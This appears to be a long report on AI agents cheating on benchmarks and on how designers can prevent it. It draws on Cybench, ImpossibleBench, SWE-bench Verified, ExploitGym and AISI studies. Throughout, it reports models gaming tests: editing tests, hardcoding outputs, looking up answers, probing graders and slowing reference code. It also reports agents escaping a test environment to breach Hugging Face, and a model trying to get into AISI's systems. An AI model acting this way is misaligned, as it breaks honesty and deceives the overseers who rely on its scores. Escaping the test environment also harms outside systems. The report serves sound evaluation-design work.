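The KernelBench result is less impressive than it looks. It comes from a single task, although all 100 tasks used the same grader. More worryingly, the first grader the loop produced rejected every honest solution. To save money, the researchers had used a fixed reference solution as the solver. That solution didn't use the standard method shown in the task's instructions, so the loop didn't detect when a fixer blocked that method. The researchers restored the 98% by adding a repair step, in which a model was given a rejected honest solution and relaxed the checks responsible.

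On Terminal-Bench, a real solver took part in every round, but the repaired graders still accepted 11 percentage points fewer honest attempts. In one task, an agent had to debug a statistical program. The fixer added a check against a reference calculation, which also rejected legitimate solutions that had changed what the program was optimising. A designer who counts only the exploits blocked would miss these wrongful rejections.

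Zhong and colleagues estimate that they spent about $5,000 on model fees in total, including the comparisons and final tests, or about $28 for each of the 177 tasks they started with or kept. The main KernelBench experiments also used eight high-end graphics chips for about 48 hours. At $28 each, repairing Mend's 500 bugs would cost about $14,000, which a company could easily afford but a small university group might not have. But Mend's tasks share a grader, so the group could start with a small sample and apply the repairs to the rest.

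Some tasks cannot be fixed. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it, but from inside the test environment the result looks the same as ordinary deletion.

### How often agents cheat on Cybench

Three audits of Cybench produced very different results. The middle one in the table is the Meerkat study by Stein, Brown and others (April 2026). The last is *Every Model Cheats* (2026), by Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, from the security company Dreadnode. The Meerkat figures also come from this paper.

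| | CAISI | Meerkat | Dreadnode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 0.3% of all runs | 3.4% of successful runs (16 of 464) | 37.1% of successful runs (78 of 210) |
| What counted | Passing because of an answer found online | Passing by finding public solutions or overwriting tests | Passing after any search for that puzzle's solution, or any probing of the test system |
| Models | Older models, up to GPT-5 | Four models implicated | 22 models, most of them newer than CAISI's, of which 21 cheated |

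The first figure has a different denominator from the other two. Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes came from 506 runs, so its rate on CAISI's basis would be 15.4%, still about fifty times CAISI's. CAISI's figure is a lower bound and rests on only four cases, three from GPT-5 and one from o3. CAISI also found that failed attempts at unintended solutions were much more common. For example, every model tried to guess a flag at least once, and none succeeded.

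Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that earlier audits found less cheating partly because the agents may have been told not to cheat. This doesn't explain CAISI's result, because its Cybench instructions had no rule against looking up flags or solutions online, as the centre admits in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. Newer models and better tools are more likely explanations. Dreadnode gave its agents a web search tool, while CAISI's agents had to reach the internet through the command line or their own programs.

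How much cheating an audit finds also depends heavily on how it defines cheating. CAISI counted a run as cheating only if the model passed because it cheated. Dreadnode counted a pass as cheated if the model had searched for a solution, even if it found nothing useful and then solved the puzzle itself. Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that cheating inflated scores by up to five times, but their experiment with instructions suggests a much smaller effect.

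Every model ran under three conditions. In the first, it had no rule about cheating. In the second, it had instructions to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to search for the solution or read the flag from the test system. In the third, it received a list of forbidden actions, a statement that the evaluation was monitored, and a threat of automatic failure. One model's run under the second condition was unusable.

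| Instruction | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Runs that passed | Passed with no sign of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

When models stopped cheating, clean passes rose from about 26% to about 35%, which suggests that cheating did not produce all the passes that involved it. GPT-5.4, the source of the fivefold figure, passed ten puzzles without a rule, two of them cleanly, and eleven with the standard rule, nine of them cleanly. It could probably have solved most of the first ten honestly. On these figures, cheating raised the average score by roughly 5 to 7 percentage points, not 15, which is still far too much for a test that people use to judge how dangerous a model is.

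Each model attempted each puzzle only once per condition, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone could change a model's result by about four puzzles out of 23. The averages are more reliable than any single model's figures.

Instructions worked well for some models. Without a rule, Claude Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 65% of the puzzles, the highest rate of any model, but under the severe rule it never did. Eight models still passed at least one puzzle by cheating under the severe rule. Runs with forbidden web searches fell from 161 to 25, while runs in which models probed the test system rose from 15 to 20. In seven cases, a model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

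CAISI has since added clearer rules and now runs its coding tests entirely offline. In its cybersecurity tests, agents may install software and visit approved sites, because CAISI had seen them make legitimate use of documentation and a public database of factored numbers. It also found that its old ban on looking up any further information about a vulnerability was too strict, because a human researcher would often download the program's source code to study it.

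### Fixing the models instead

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has some sympathy with the view that developers should train models not to cheat, and that designers should stop trying to make evaluations cheat-proof. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI's 2026 study of its own cybersecurity tests, found that every model tried to cheat. The rates for the five models ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI found no clear relationship between cheating and capability, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. It calls training models not to cheat "a more fundamental fix", but warns that this may not be easy.

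Better tests can't fully solve the problem, because a designer who protects a grader still can't protect every computer on the internet that a model might search for answers. In one of AISI's cases, a misconfigured task was impossible to solve, and the model wrote a program and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt failed, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

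There is also good evidence that training can reduce cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9% among 13 models, with large differences related to how developers had trained them. In December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals, citing the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of public tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026, in Ukrainian) adds 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

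These rates may not carry over to other tests. Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs but 11.2% of CheatBench's. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a cheating rate of about 30% for Opus 5.5 on a third benchmark, still in development, and about 10% for Fable 5.2. But in one environment, adding a line that described it as a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1. peralice calls these results very tentative, since they took only a couple of days. If they hold up, a low cheating rate on a recognisable test is weak evidence of honesty elsewhere. Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in an ordinary Terminal-Bench task.

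Designers remain responsible even as models improve, because they can't choose which models take the test. Suppose two agents can each repair half of Mend's bugs, and one of them also copies the fixes for another tenth. The dishonest agent scores 60% and the honest one 50%, so Mend penalises the developer who trained its model properly. Developers also train models on tests like Mend, and training with an exploitable grader can reinforce the cheating they are trying to remove.

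Hardening the environment cut exploits by 87.7% in Thaman's benchmark, as Kouremetis and colleagues note. Many models tend to exploit the same flaws. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, in which agents must exploit a known software vulnerability, NIST counts at least 4.8% of runs as successful cheating. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic passed by crashing the server without using that vulnerability, and several models found the same loopholes in the same tasks.

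### What a careful designer could have prevented

Some precautions would have taken almost no effort. Removing answers from the agent's folders takes a few hours or days. In Dreadnode's experiment, a paragraph of rules cut attempted cheating by nearly half, and a sterner one cut it by about three-quarters. Designers can also check that an agent that does nothing scores zero on every task, which takes less compute than a normal run. They can have a language model read the transcripts of the first real runs and pass suspicious ones to a person. Asking the tested model whether it cheated is even easier but doesn't work well, since the models AISI tested described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

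Separating the grader from the agent takes little work only if designers plan for it from the start, when they can arrange to copy the agent's finished work to a clean machine and grade it there. Once hundreds of tasks depend on a shared environment, separating them may require rebuilding the benchmark, and Wang and colleagues found that smaller patches didn't work. Failing to separate the two was the most damaging mistake their audit found, and careful designers could have avoided it.

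How much blame designers deserve for such security flaws depends on when they were working. SWE-bench's original designers, who had published by 2024, could reasonably have thought of the agent as a source of code to test rather than an opponent. By January 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had seen models change tests and scoring code, often successfully. The designers of FrontierSWE, a 2026 benchmark, have a much weaker excuse, because it still let the agent and the grader work in the same environment and accepted a score file that the agent could have written.

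Easy precautions would not have caught everything. In Zhong and colleagues' study, KernelBench scored a program by comparing its speed with that of a reference program. One hacker that could read the grader slowed down the reference, which produced a reported speed-up of almost 94,000 times. A stronger model that couldn't see the grader never found this exploit in 49 attempts on the same task, so it would be unfair to blame a designer for missing it too.

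## What happens when a test contains tasks that cannot be solved?

A model under test at the AI Security Institute tried to get into the institute's own systems while working on a task that had no solution. If a model that stops and says such a task cannot be solved gets the same zero as one that fails, only cheating can raise the score.

Suppose the checks for 50 of Mend's 500 bugs reject every correct repair. Model A repairs 60% of the other 450 bugs and leaves the 50 alone, so it passes 270 and scores 54%. Model B repairs 56% of the 450, which is 252, but hardcodes the expected outputs for 20 of the impossible ones. It passes 272, scores 54.4% and ranks first.

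Unsolvable tasks do more harm in training, because training can then reinforce only cheats. When a bug can be fixed, training usually reinforces some real fixes along with any cheats.

### ImpossibleBench

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models cheat on deliberately impossible coding tasks. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, and had a language model rewrite the automated tests to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong result. In the "conflicting" version, two tests demand different results from the same input. They discarded any SWE-bench task whose rewritten tests passed with either the original human fix or an empty change.

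The agents could read and edit the tests, but they were instructed to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass therefore meant the agent had cheated.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. On the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 2.9% of the time. These models are more than a year old, and letting agents edit the tests made cheating unusually easy, so the rates are weak evidence of how current models behave in ordinary work. The comparisons between set-ups are more useful to a designer.

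The agents had instructions to stop, but after a failed submission they received feedback and had to carry on. Zhong and colleagues then added an exit, a phrase that an agent could submit to ask for human help and end the run at once. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on the original tasks. The exit made much less difference to Opus 4.1. Because the exit earned no points, much of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3 probably came from having no way to finish.

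The wording of the instructions also affected how often models cheated, though less on harder tasks. The strictest instruction cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, but a similar change cut it only from 66% to 54% on the SWE-bench tasks. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but also lowered honest scores. Making the tests read-only restored the honest scores, but agents could still write code that recognised particular tests.

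### How SWE-bench Verified came to reject right answers

Designers also create impossible tasks by accident. SWE-bench's tests come from the programmers who originally fixed the bugs, and a test written to check one repair may reject another that works just as well. OpenAI knew about this in 2024, when it had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

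OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One description asked for a new feature in a code-checking tool, and the tests failed any solution without a function called "get_annotation". In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't ask for. One task described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests covered three. The remaining 5.1% had assorted problems.

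All these flaws make tests reject correct answers. They affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and the best models scored 80.9% at the time. OpenAI's audit was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong answers, because such tests make a task look solved and the audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed.

A flawed test also rewards a model for having seen the answer. The name "get_annotation" appears in the original fix, so a model that remembers the fix can pass a task that a better programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them it recalled the release notes that mentioned the unstated detail. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. A high score on impossible tasks is therefore a useful sign of contamination.

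OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. Engineers who reviewed the tasks judged 34.1% broken. For 9.4% of all tasks, their most common complaint was a test so weak that incomplete repairs could pass. The other 25% or so had different faults, mostly tests that reject right answers, yet the best model passed 80.3% of the tasks. If the engineers were right, some models must have passed tasks that they had no fair way to pass. They may have guessed the missing details, but Cursor found that Opus 4.8 Max looked up most of its successful fixes on this benchmark, which suggests that other models may have looked up answers too.

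As Ganhotra points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), OpenAI published the findings of both audits but not its verdicts on individual tasks. Other operators therefore can't simply drop the broken tasks.

### ExploitGym

SWE-bench Verified's designers believed they had removed the impossible tasks, whereas Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) knew that *ExploitGym* might still contain some. Their benchmark collects 898 known security flaws in real software. An agent has to turn each flaw into a working attack on a test copy of the program and retrieve a secret flag. A second AI agent then checks that the attack used the specified flaw. Academic researchers designed the benchmark, and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave feedback, arranged access to models and helped with some of the runs. The best model solved 157 tasks in the standard two hours. Across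 all runs, including some of six hours, models solved 239.

Many real flaws can crash a program but can't give an attacker control of it. According to the paper's limitations section, some failures may come from flaws "where success is impossible", and the researchers lacked a known solution for every task. The paper doesn't estimate how many tasks are impossible. The researchers later estimated that 60–70% of the tasks are solvable in the standard setting, where the software's usual protections are off, as reported in abstatisticalconsulting's *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*. With the protections on, the share is probably lower.

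The benchmark also gave no credit for recognising a hopeless task. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 often judged a flaw unusable and stopped early. It solved seven tasks, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6, which worked on each task for more than four times as long on average. Some of Opus 4.7's early stops may have been mistakes, but correct ones also earned no credit. In a few runs, agents judged a flaw unusable and looked for a different one to attack.

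In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models before the incident. These tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed while cheating, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) also concluded that impossible tasks drove agents to search widely for ways to cheat.

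The 93% figure doesn't separate impossible tasks from very hard ones. The researchers' estimate implies about 270 to 360 impossible tasks, well above 198. The gap probably comes from grading. OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, so it would have accepted an attack through a different flaw. Such attacks were common in the original study, where GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the specified flaw for only 120 of them.

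This difference between the graders also affected what the agents did. Some had read the published paper and code, so they expected a second check on how they had obtained the flag. Most already had a flag that OpenAI's grader would have accepted, but many kept cheating to satisfy a check that OpenAI wasn't running. According to OpenAI, this gained them nothing in the evaluation. The researchers had sensibly added the check to catch shortcuts. But an operator who replaces part of a public grader can't assume that agents will respond to the replacement, because they may know only the published version.

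### Dividing the responsibility

The tests of contribution, foreseeability, prevention and role give different results for ExploitGym's academic designers, for OpenAI as operator, and for OpenAI as the company that trained the models.

The academics contributed by including tasks that nobody knew to be solvable and by scoring an honest stop as a failure. Jingxuan He, one of the designers, said that they had assumed models would look for shortcuts and had built a way to detect them (The Star, *Creator of test that OpenAI models tried to cheat sounds alarm*, 2026). But the cheating that Jingxuan He had seen before stayed inside the test environment, and an intrusion on another company is arguably a different kind of event. Removing every impossible task would have been extremely difficult, since failing to find an attack doesn't prove that none exists. Labelling the tasks known to be solvable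 would have been much easier, because some of the Linux tasks came from a programme that supplies complete working attacks, and the designers' own runs had identified 239 tasks that at least one model could solve. When they ran the benchmark themselves, they restricted the agents' network access, but they couldn't make other operators do the same.

As the operator, OpenAI does worse than the designers on every test of responsibility. It decided how long the agents could work and which safeguards to use. Some of its staff co-wrote the paper, so it could have read the designers' warning, and its own results showed which tasks no model had solved. According to its technical report, OpenAI checked the warning when it investigated the incident afterwards. An internal team had also noticed unauthorised internet access in late May.

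OpenAI could reasonably say that it needed the 198 unsolved tasks, because a company tests for dangerous abilities partly to learn when a new model can do what no earlier one could. It would miss this if it dropped every task its models had failed. But that doesn't explain running the tasks for so long without closer monitoring. OpenAI found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its ordinary products also cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of up to 100 or more. OpenAI had turned safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities, but a rule against attacking anything outside the task need not hide those abilities. In Dreadnode's Cybench experiment, agents passed more often without cheating when they had a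 rule against it.

OpenAI says that earlier, when it was training its models, broken tools, missing files and similar faults left some tasks with no intended solution, and that models sometimes earned rewards for getting round the limits of their environment. One agent had to set a particular update time on a social media post, but the interface had no way to do this. The agent found an unauthorised way to change the time and received the reward. This kind of behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident.

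In its defence, OpenAI correctly says that it can't guarantee a fair solution to every problem when training on this scale, and that persistence is valuable in a model that works for long periods. But ImpossibleBench had shown nine months before the incident that OpenAI's models often cheated on impossible tasks, and that giving them a simple way to exit could greatly reduce the cheating. A company that trains models to persist should expect to have to teach them when to stop, since only the company can do that.

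The designers gave an honest warning in the limitations section, which moves much of the blame to an operator whose employees had helped with the paper. The warning was less useful to other readers. Without an estimate of how many tasks were impossible, they couldn't tell that 157 successes out of 898, or 17%, might mean 25–29% of the solvable tasks, a considerable understatement for a test of dangerous abilities. Operators also need to know which tasks are doubtful, and the warning was too general to identify them. The designers could have labelled each task in the files that operators download.

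### Checking tasks and rewarding honest reports

Running a known solution through the grader catches a task that nothing can pass, but it would have missed "get_annotation", because the original fix contains the function that the tests require. A designer therefore also needs solutions from people or models who have seen only the description. If reviewers consider one of these correct but it fails the tests, the task needs repair.

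Reading tasks carefully is not enough, since three engineers had approved every task in SWE-bench Verified and some were still broken. Better models have made checking easier. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's automated filter examined models' attempts and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task. The engineers found 249 broken tasks, while the agents and researcher found 200, so the agent-assisted review was useful but somewhat lenient.

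When checking can't establish whether a task can be solved, as with many of the vulnerabilities in ExploitGym, the designer can label each task as having a known solution, solved by some model, or never solved. Operators could then report a separate score for the tasks known to be solvable, and give the unsolved ones shorter runs and closer monitoring. The labels should be hidden from the models, because a model that saw them could stop at once on every unsolved task and never reveal a new ability.

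A test can also give credit for correctly reporting that a task is broken. OpenAI says it is expanding the use of graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Such rewards could teach models to give up on hard tasks. A designer can limit this risk by mixing in some deliberately impossible tasks, as ImpossibleBench does, and rewarding only correct reports.

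Suppose Mend gives one point for a repair and one for correctly reporting a broken bug. If a model estimates that a bug has probability b of being broken, and that it could repair a sound one half the time, its expected score is b for reporting and (1 − b) × 0.5 for attempting a repair. Reporting scores better only if b is more than a third. If a correct report earns half a point, the threshold rises to a half, so the designer can use the size of the credit to decide how long a model should persist.

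Giving credit for reporting broken tasks won't by itself prevent cheating if the cheat nearly always works. If a correct report earns a full point, a model that is 90% sure a task is broken has an expected score of 0.9 from reporting it, but 0.95 from an exploit that succeeds 95% of the time. If the grader catches half of these exploits and gives them zero, the expected score from cheating falls to about 0.48, and reporting becomes the better choice.

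The designer can't immediately score reports of previously unknown flaws, but a person should review any task that several models report. OpenAI's engineers found the fault in "get_annotation" only after the benchmark had been in use for about 18 months. A model rewarded for reporting flaws might have pointed it out much sooner.

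## What should designers document before release?

ExploitGym's warning about impossible tasks appeared in the limitations section of a research paper. Researchers have been proposing standard documents for this kind of information since 2018. The proposals cover the data's origin and purpose fairly well, but include much less about how a model or developer could score well without doing the work.

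### Datasheets and model cards

Electronic components come with a datasheet that gives their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the same for the data used to train and test models. They want dataset creators to read all the datasheet's questions before collecting data, while they can still change their plans. They also don't want software to fill in the answers, because part of the aim is to make creators think.

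Careful answers to some of the questions would bring up gaming, though none of the questions is about it. One is what data each item consists of. The Mend group would have to reply that each item is a program, a description of the fault and the program's full version history, and in writing that, they might well notice that the history contains the answer. Gebru and colleagues also ask who created the dataset, on whose behalf, and who paid. They note that a datasheet doesn't demonstrate construct validity, though it may contain enough information to show that validity is lacking.

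Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describe a trained model's performance, intended use and limitations. The developer writes the card, so it would be a natural place to list the benchmarks they tuned the model for. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that the papers on datasheets and model cards each have more than 2,000 citations, and that the model-sharing site Hugging Face has adopted model cards. This is good evidence that both formats are popular, but it doesn't show how honestly people fill them in.

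Adding a few questions to a form that people already use may be easier than persuading them to adopt a new one. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) argues that datasheets already hold some of the relevant security information and need only a few more questions. The same approach could work for documenting how a metric might be gamed.

### Reward Reports

Datasheets and model cards describe a dataset or model at one moment, but a deployed system changes as users react to it and its owner retrains it. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes a document that designers keep updating. It records what a system optimises, why the designers chose that target, and what they changed later.

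Under "known failure modes", the designer describes any earlier reward hacking in the same field and explains how the current system avoids it. Under "oversight metrics", they list what they monitor but leave out of the reward, and say why. Under "update triggers", they name events that would make them reopen the report, such as a measurement crossing a safety threshold.

Such a report might have caught the sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update. OpenAI would have had to state how it weighted the new signal from users' ratings against the other signals. It should also have listed sycophancy as a known failure mode and named a measurement, outside the reward, that would detect it. OpenAI had no such measurement, so whoever approved the update would have seen a blank entry. The entry should give a test and its result, because a company could otherwise fill it with a reassuring sentence.

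A designer who lists only earlier failures will miss new exploits, and most designers of agent benchmarks in 2023 had few earlier failures to list. The broader worry was already familiar, since *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) had included reward hacking and Goodhart's law among the risks of designing reinforcement learning systems.

Gilbert and colleagues wrote sample Reward Reports for four systems, including Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. They worked with the chatbot's designers and raised questions such as which outputs would make Meta take it offline. The samples show that people can write a Reward Report for a real product, but not that writing one changes what a company does.

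### Cards for benchmarks and their results

*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) provides a documentation template specifically for benchmarks, with fields for the goal, data, scoring method and baseline results. The fields most relevant to gaming are "limitations", "out-of-scope uses" and "validation", and there is no field for shortcuts or funding. In the sample card for RealToxicityPrompts, a test of whether models produce toxic text, the limitations field lists heavy reliance on an automatic toxicity detector that may misclassify text. A reader could infer that a model might learn to exploit the detector's errors, but the template does not require the designer to say so.

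To test the template, Sokol and colleagues generated draft cards automatically from published papers and asked the benchmarks' authors to check them. The authors viewed the cards favourably, and the method saves a lot of work. But a draft can contain only what the paper's authors knew and chose to write. A card for GLUE could have included the flaw in WNLI, because GLUE's designers had published it, but a card based on the original SWE-bench paper would have omitted the problem of agents looking up fixes in the version history, unless an author thought of it while checking.

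More templates followed in 2025 and 2026. *Eval Factsheets*, by researchers at Meta, is a questionnaire with some mandatory items. Its last part covers an evaluation's reliability, validity and robustness, and gaming would fit there. *EvalCards* (2025) covers what developers report when they evaluate general-purpose models. It argues that a document about a benchmark can't show readers the conditions under which a developer ran it, and that model cards have no dedicated structure for safety evaluations.

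*Evaluation Cards* (2026) combines information about benchmarks with data from actual runs. This could expose some gaming that a designer's own document would not, such as a developer allowing ten attempts at each task and reporting the result as if it came from one. The format deliberately lets evaluators leave fields blank, since a partly completed record is still useful for comparison. This should encourage more people to take part. But a designer with something awkward to disclose about gaming has the strongest reason to leave the gaming field blank, so it would be better to make that field compulsory and accept "we did not check" as an answer.

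### What BetterBench scored

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 existing benchmarks on 46 criteria for good practice, drawn from earlier literature and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. The abstract on the conference's website gives 40 practices and 25 benchmarks, but the full paper gives 46 and 24, as does *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

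A benchmark got 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning it without meeting it, and 0 otherwise. At least two of the researchers reviewed each benchmark independently and then agreed on a score. They regarded an average of 10 as reasonably good. The benchmarks averaged about 11 for design, 10 for both documentation and maintenance, and only 6 for implementation. Seventeen of the 24 had no easy way to reproduce the results in the original paper, and four more had one for only some of the results. Fourteen had neither repeated runs nor any reported statistical uncertainty.

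The widely used MMLU scored lowest, with a weighted average of 5.5, while GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, scored 11.0. Reuel and colleagues point out that developers had announced models with results on both tests without mentioning the difference in quality.

Two of the criteria help against contamination. Designers should put a unique string in the test files, so that developers can filter them out of training data, and should include a task that detects whether a model has trained on the test. Reuel and colleagues discuss resistance to gaming more generally, but they left it out of the scoring, along with other considerations that depend on context or are hard for outsiders to verify. A benchmark could get full marks on all 46 criteria even if its version history contained every answer. Leaving out resistance to gaming was reasonable in 2024 for people reviewing benchmarks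 by hand. Now that tools such as BenchJack can attack a benchmark automatically, an assessor could at least ask whether the designers have tried one.

The assessment is itself a metric, and designers could game it. Every criterion has equal weight within its stage. Maintenance has only three criteria, so adding a contact person to a website can raise the maintenance score by 5 points. Implementation has 11, so reporting statistical uncertainty, which takes much more work, raises that score by at most 1.4. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that a benchmark whose designers do only the easy things is still better than one whose designers do nothing. They are right, but a buyer who sees only the average could be misled.

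### Does the score measure the skill?

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined whether benchmark papers give readers reason to believe that a score measures what its designers say it does. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences and used keywords, a language model and then human reviewers to select 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark. A team of 29 experts coded each paper.

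About 78% of the papers defined the ability they tested, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewers credited 53.4% with offering evidence of construct validity, but they were generous, counting some papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. When a second reviewer coded 46 of the papers, agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so small differences between these percentages mean little. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the most influential.

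Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations, each with a checklist:

1. Define what the benchmark measures.
2. Measure that and nothing else.
3. Choose representative tasks.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination.
6. Compare models statistically.
7. Analyse errors.
8. Justify the claim to validity.

They want designers to publish the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for each skipped item, though they don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item. A reason is harder to fake than a tick, and it lets users decide whether the omission matters for their purpose.

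Bean and colleagues recommend studying common failures to see whether models failed for the wrong reason, such as an awkward answer format. But a model that games a test passes it, so the designer should also read a sample of successes, especially on tasks that the model should have found difficult.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two statistical checks. Scores on several tests of the same ability, such as mathematical reasoning, should rise and fall together, and they should agree more closely with each other than with scores on tests of something else. Before release, the Mend group could run 20 existing models on Mend, the rival test Patch and a general-knowledge quiz. If Mend agreed more closely with the quiz than with Patch, it would probably not be measuring program repair in particular. Agreement with Patch would be weaker evidence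 than it looks, because the two tests would also agree if both left fixes in the version history.

### Two checklists for agent benchmarks

The most specific questions about gaming come from researchers who had seen agents do it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, whose three parts cover whether an agent can solve a task only if it has the intended ability, whether passing the grader means that the agent solved the task, and how the designers report their results. The Agent-Eval Checklist, which Wang and colleagues published with BenchJack in 2026, is narrower and closer to a security review.

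| | Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Agent-Eval Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 43 items in three parts | 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups |
| Hidden answers | Isolate the agent fully from the correct answers | Keep answers out of the agent's files, and grade outside its environment |
| Language model as judge | Show evidence that the judge is accurate and agrees with people | Mark off the agent's text and remove anything that looks like an instruction |
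| Short text answers | Make sure an agent can't pass by listing every possible answer | Require exact or nearly exact matches |
| Crashes | Detect failures of outside services and stop the run | Don't silently drop crashed tasks from the total |
| Impossible tasks | Check each task and supply an automatic solver | No question |
| Reporting | Estimate how much the remaining flaws affect scores | No question |

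Designers can easily overlook how a grader treats crashes. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 tasks, fails 20 and crashes on the other 30. If the grader drops the crashes, the score rises from 50% to 71%, and training on that score would reward the agent for crashing whenever a task looked hard.

Designers of agent benchmarks should use both the 2025 and 2026 checklists. The 2025 checklist is better at finding tests that reject correct work, such as the ones that spoiled SWE-bench Verified. The 2026 checklist gives programmers more exact instructions and includes a general question for reviewers to ask about each input to a grader: "what if the agent controlled this?"

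Wang and colleagues recommend running an agent that returns nothing and treating any score above zero as a flaw in the benchmark. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent should leave the customer's booking alone. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned nothing passed all of these tasks and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. The designers were right to include impossible requests, but they could have distinguished a sensible refusal from silence by requiring the agent to tell the customer why it could not make the change.

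Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in the tasks, seven had flaws in the grading, and none met every item on reporting. For eight of the ten, the designers did not acknowledge weaknesses in the design or implementation.

The best evidence that a checklist can improve a benchmark comes from CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software vulnerabilities. Its grader counted one kind of database attack as successful if a certain command appeared in a log, even when the database had never run the command. In trial runs, agents also succeeded suspiciously often at another kind of attack, because they could reach a server by a route that should have been closed. Repairing these faults reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the result. The improvement is large,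 but this is a single case, and some of the researchers behind the checklist had also built CVE-Bench. Nobody tested whether the same experts could have improved the benchmark as much in the same time without a checklist.

There is no comparable before-and-after test of the Agent-Eval Checklist. Since BenchJack's repairs worked only on soundly designed benchmarks, designers should go through the checklist's questions before building anything.

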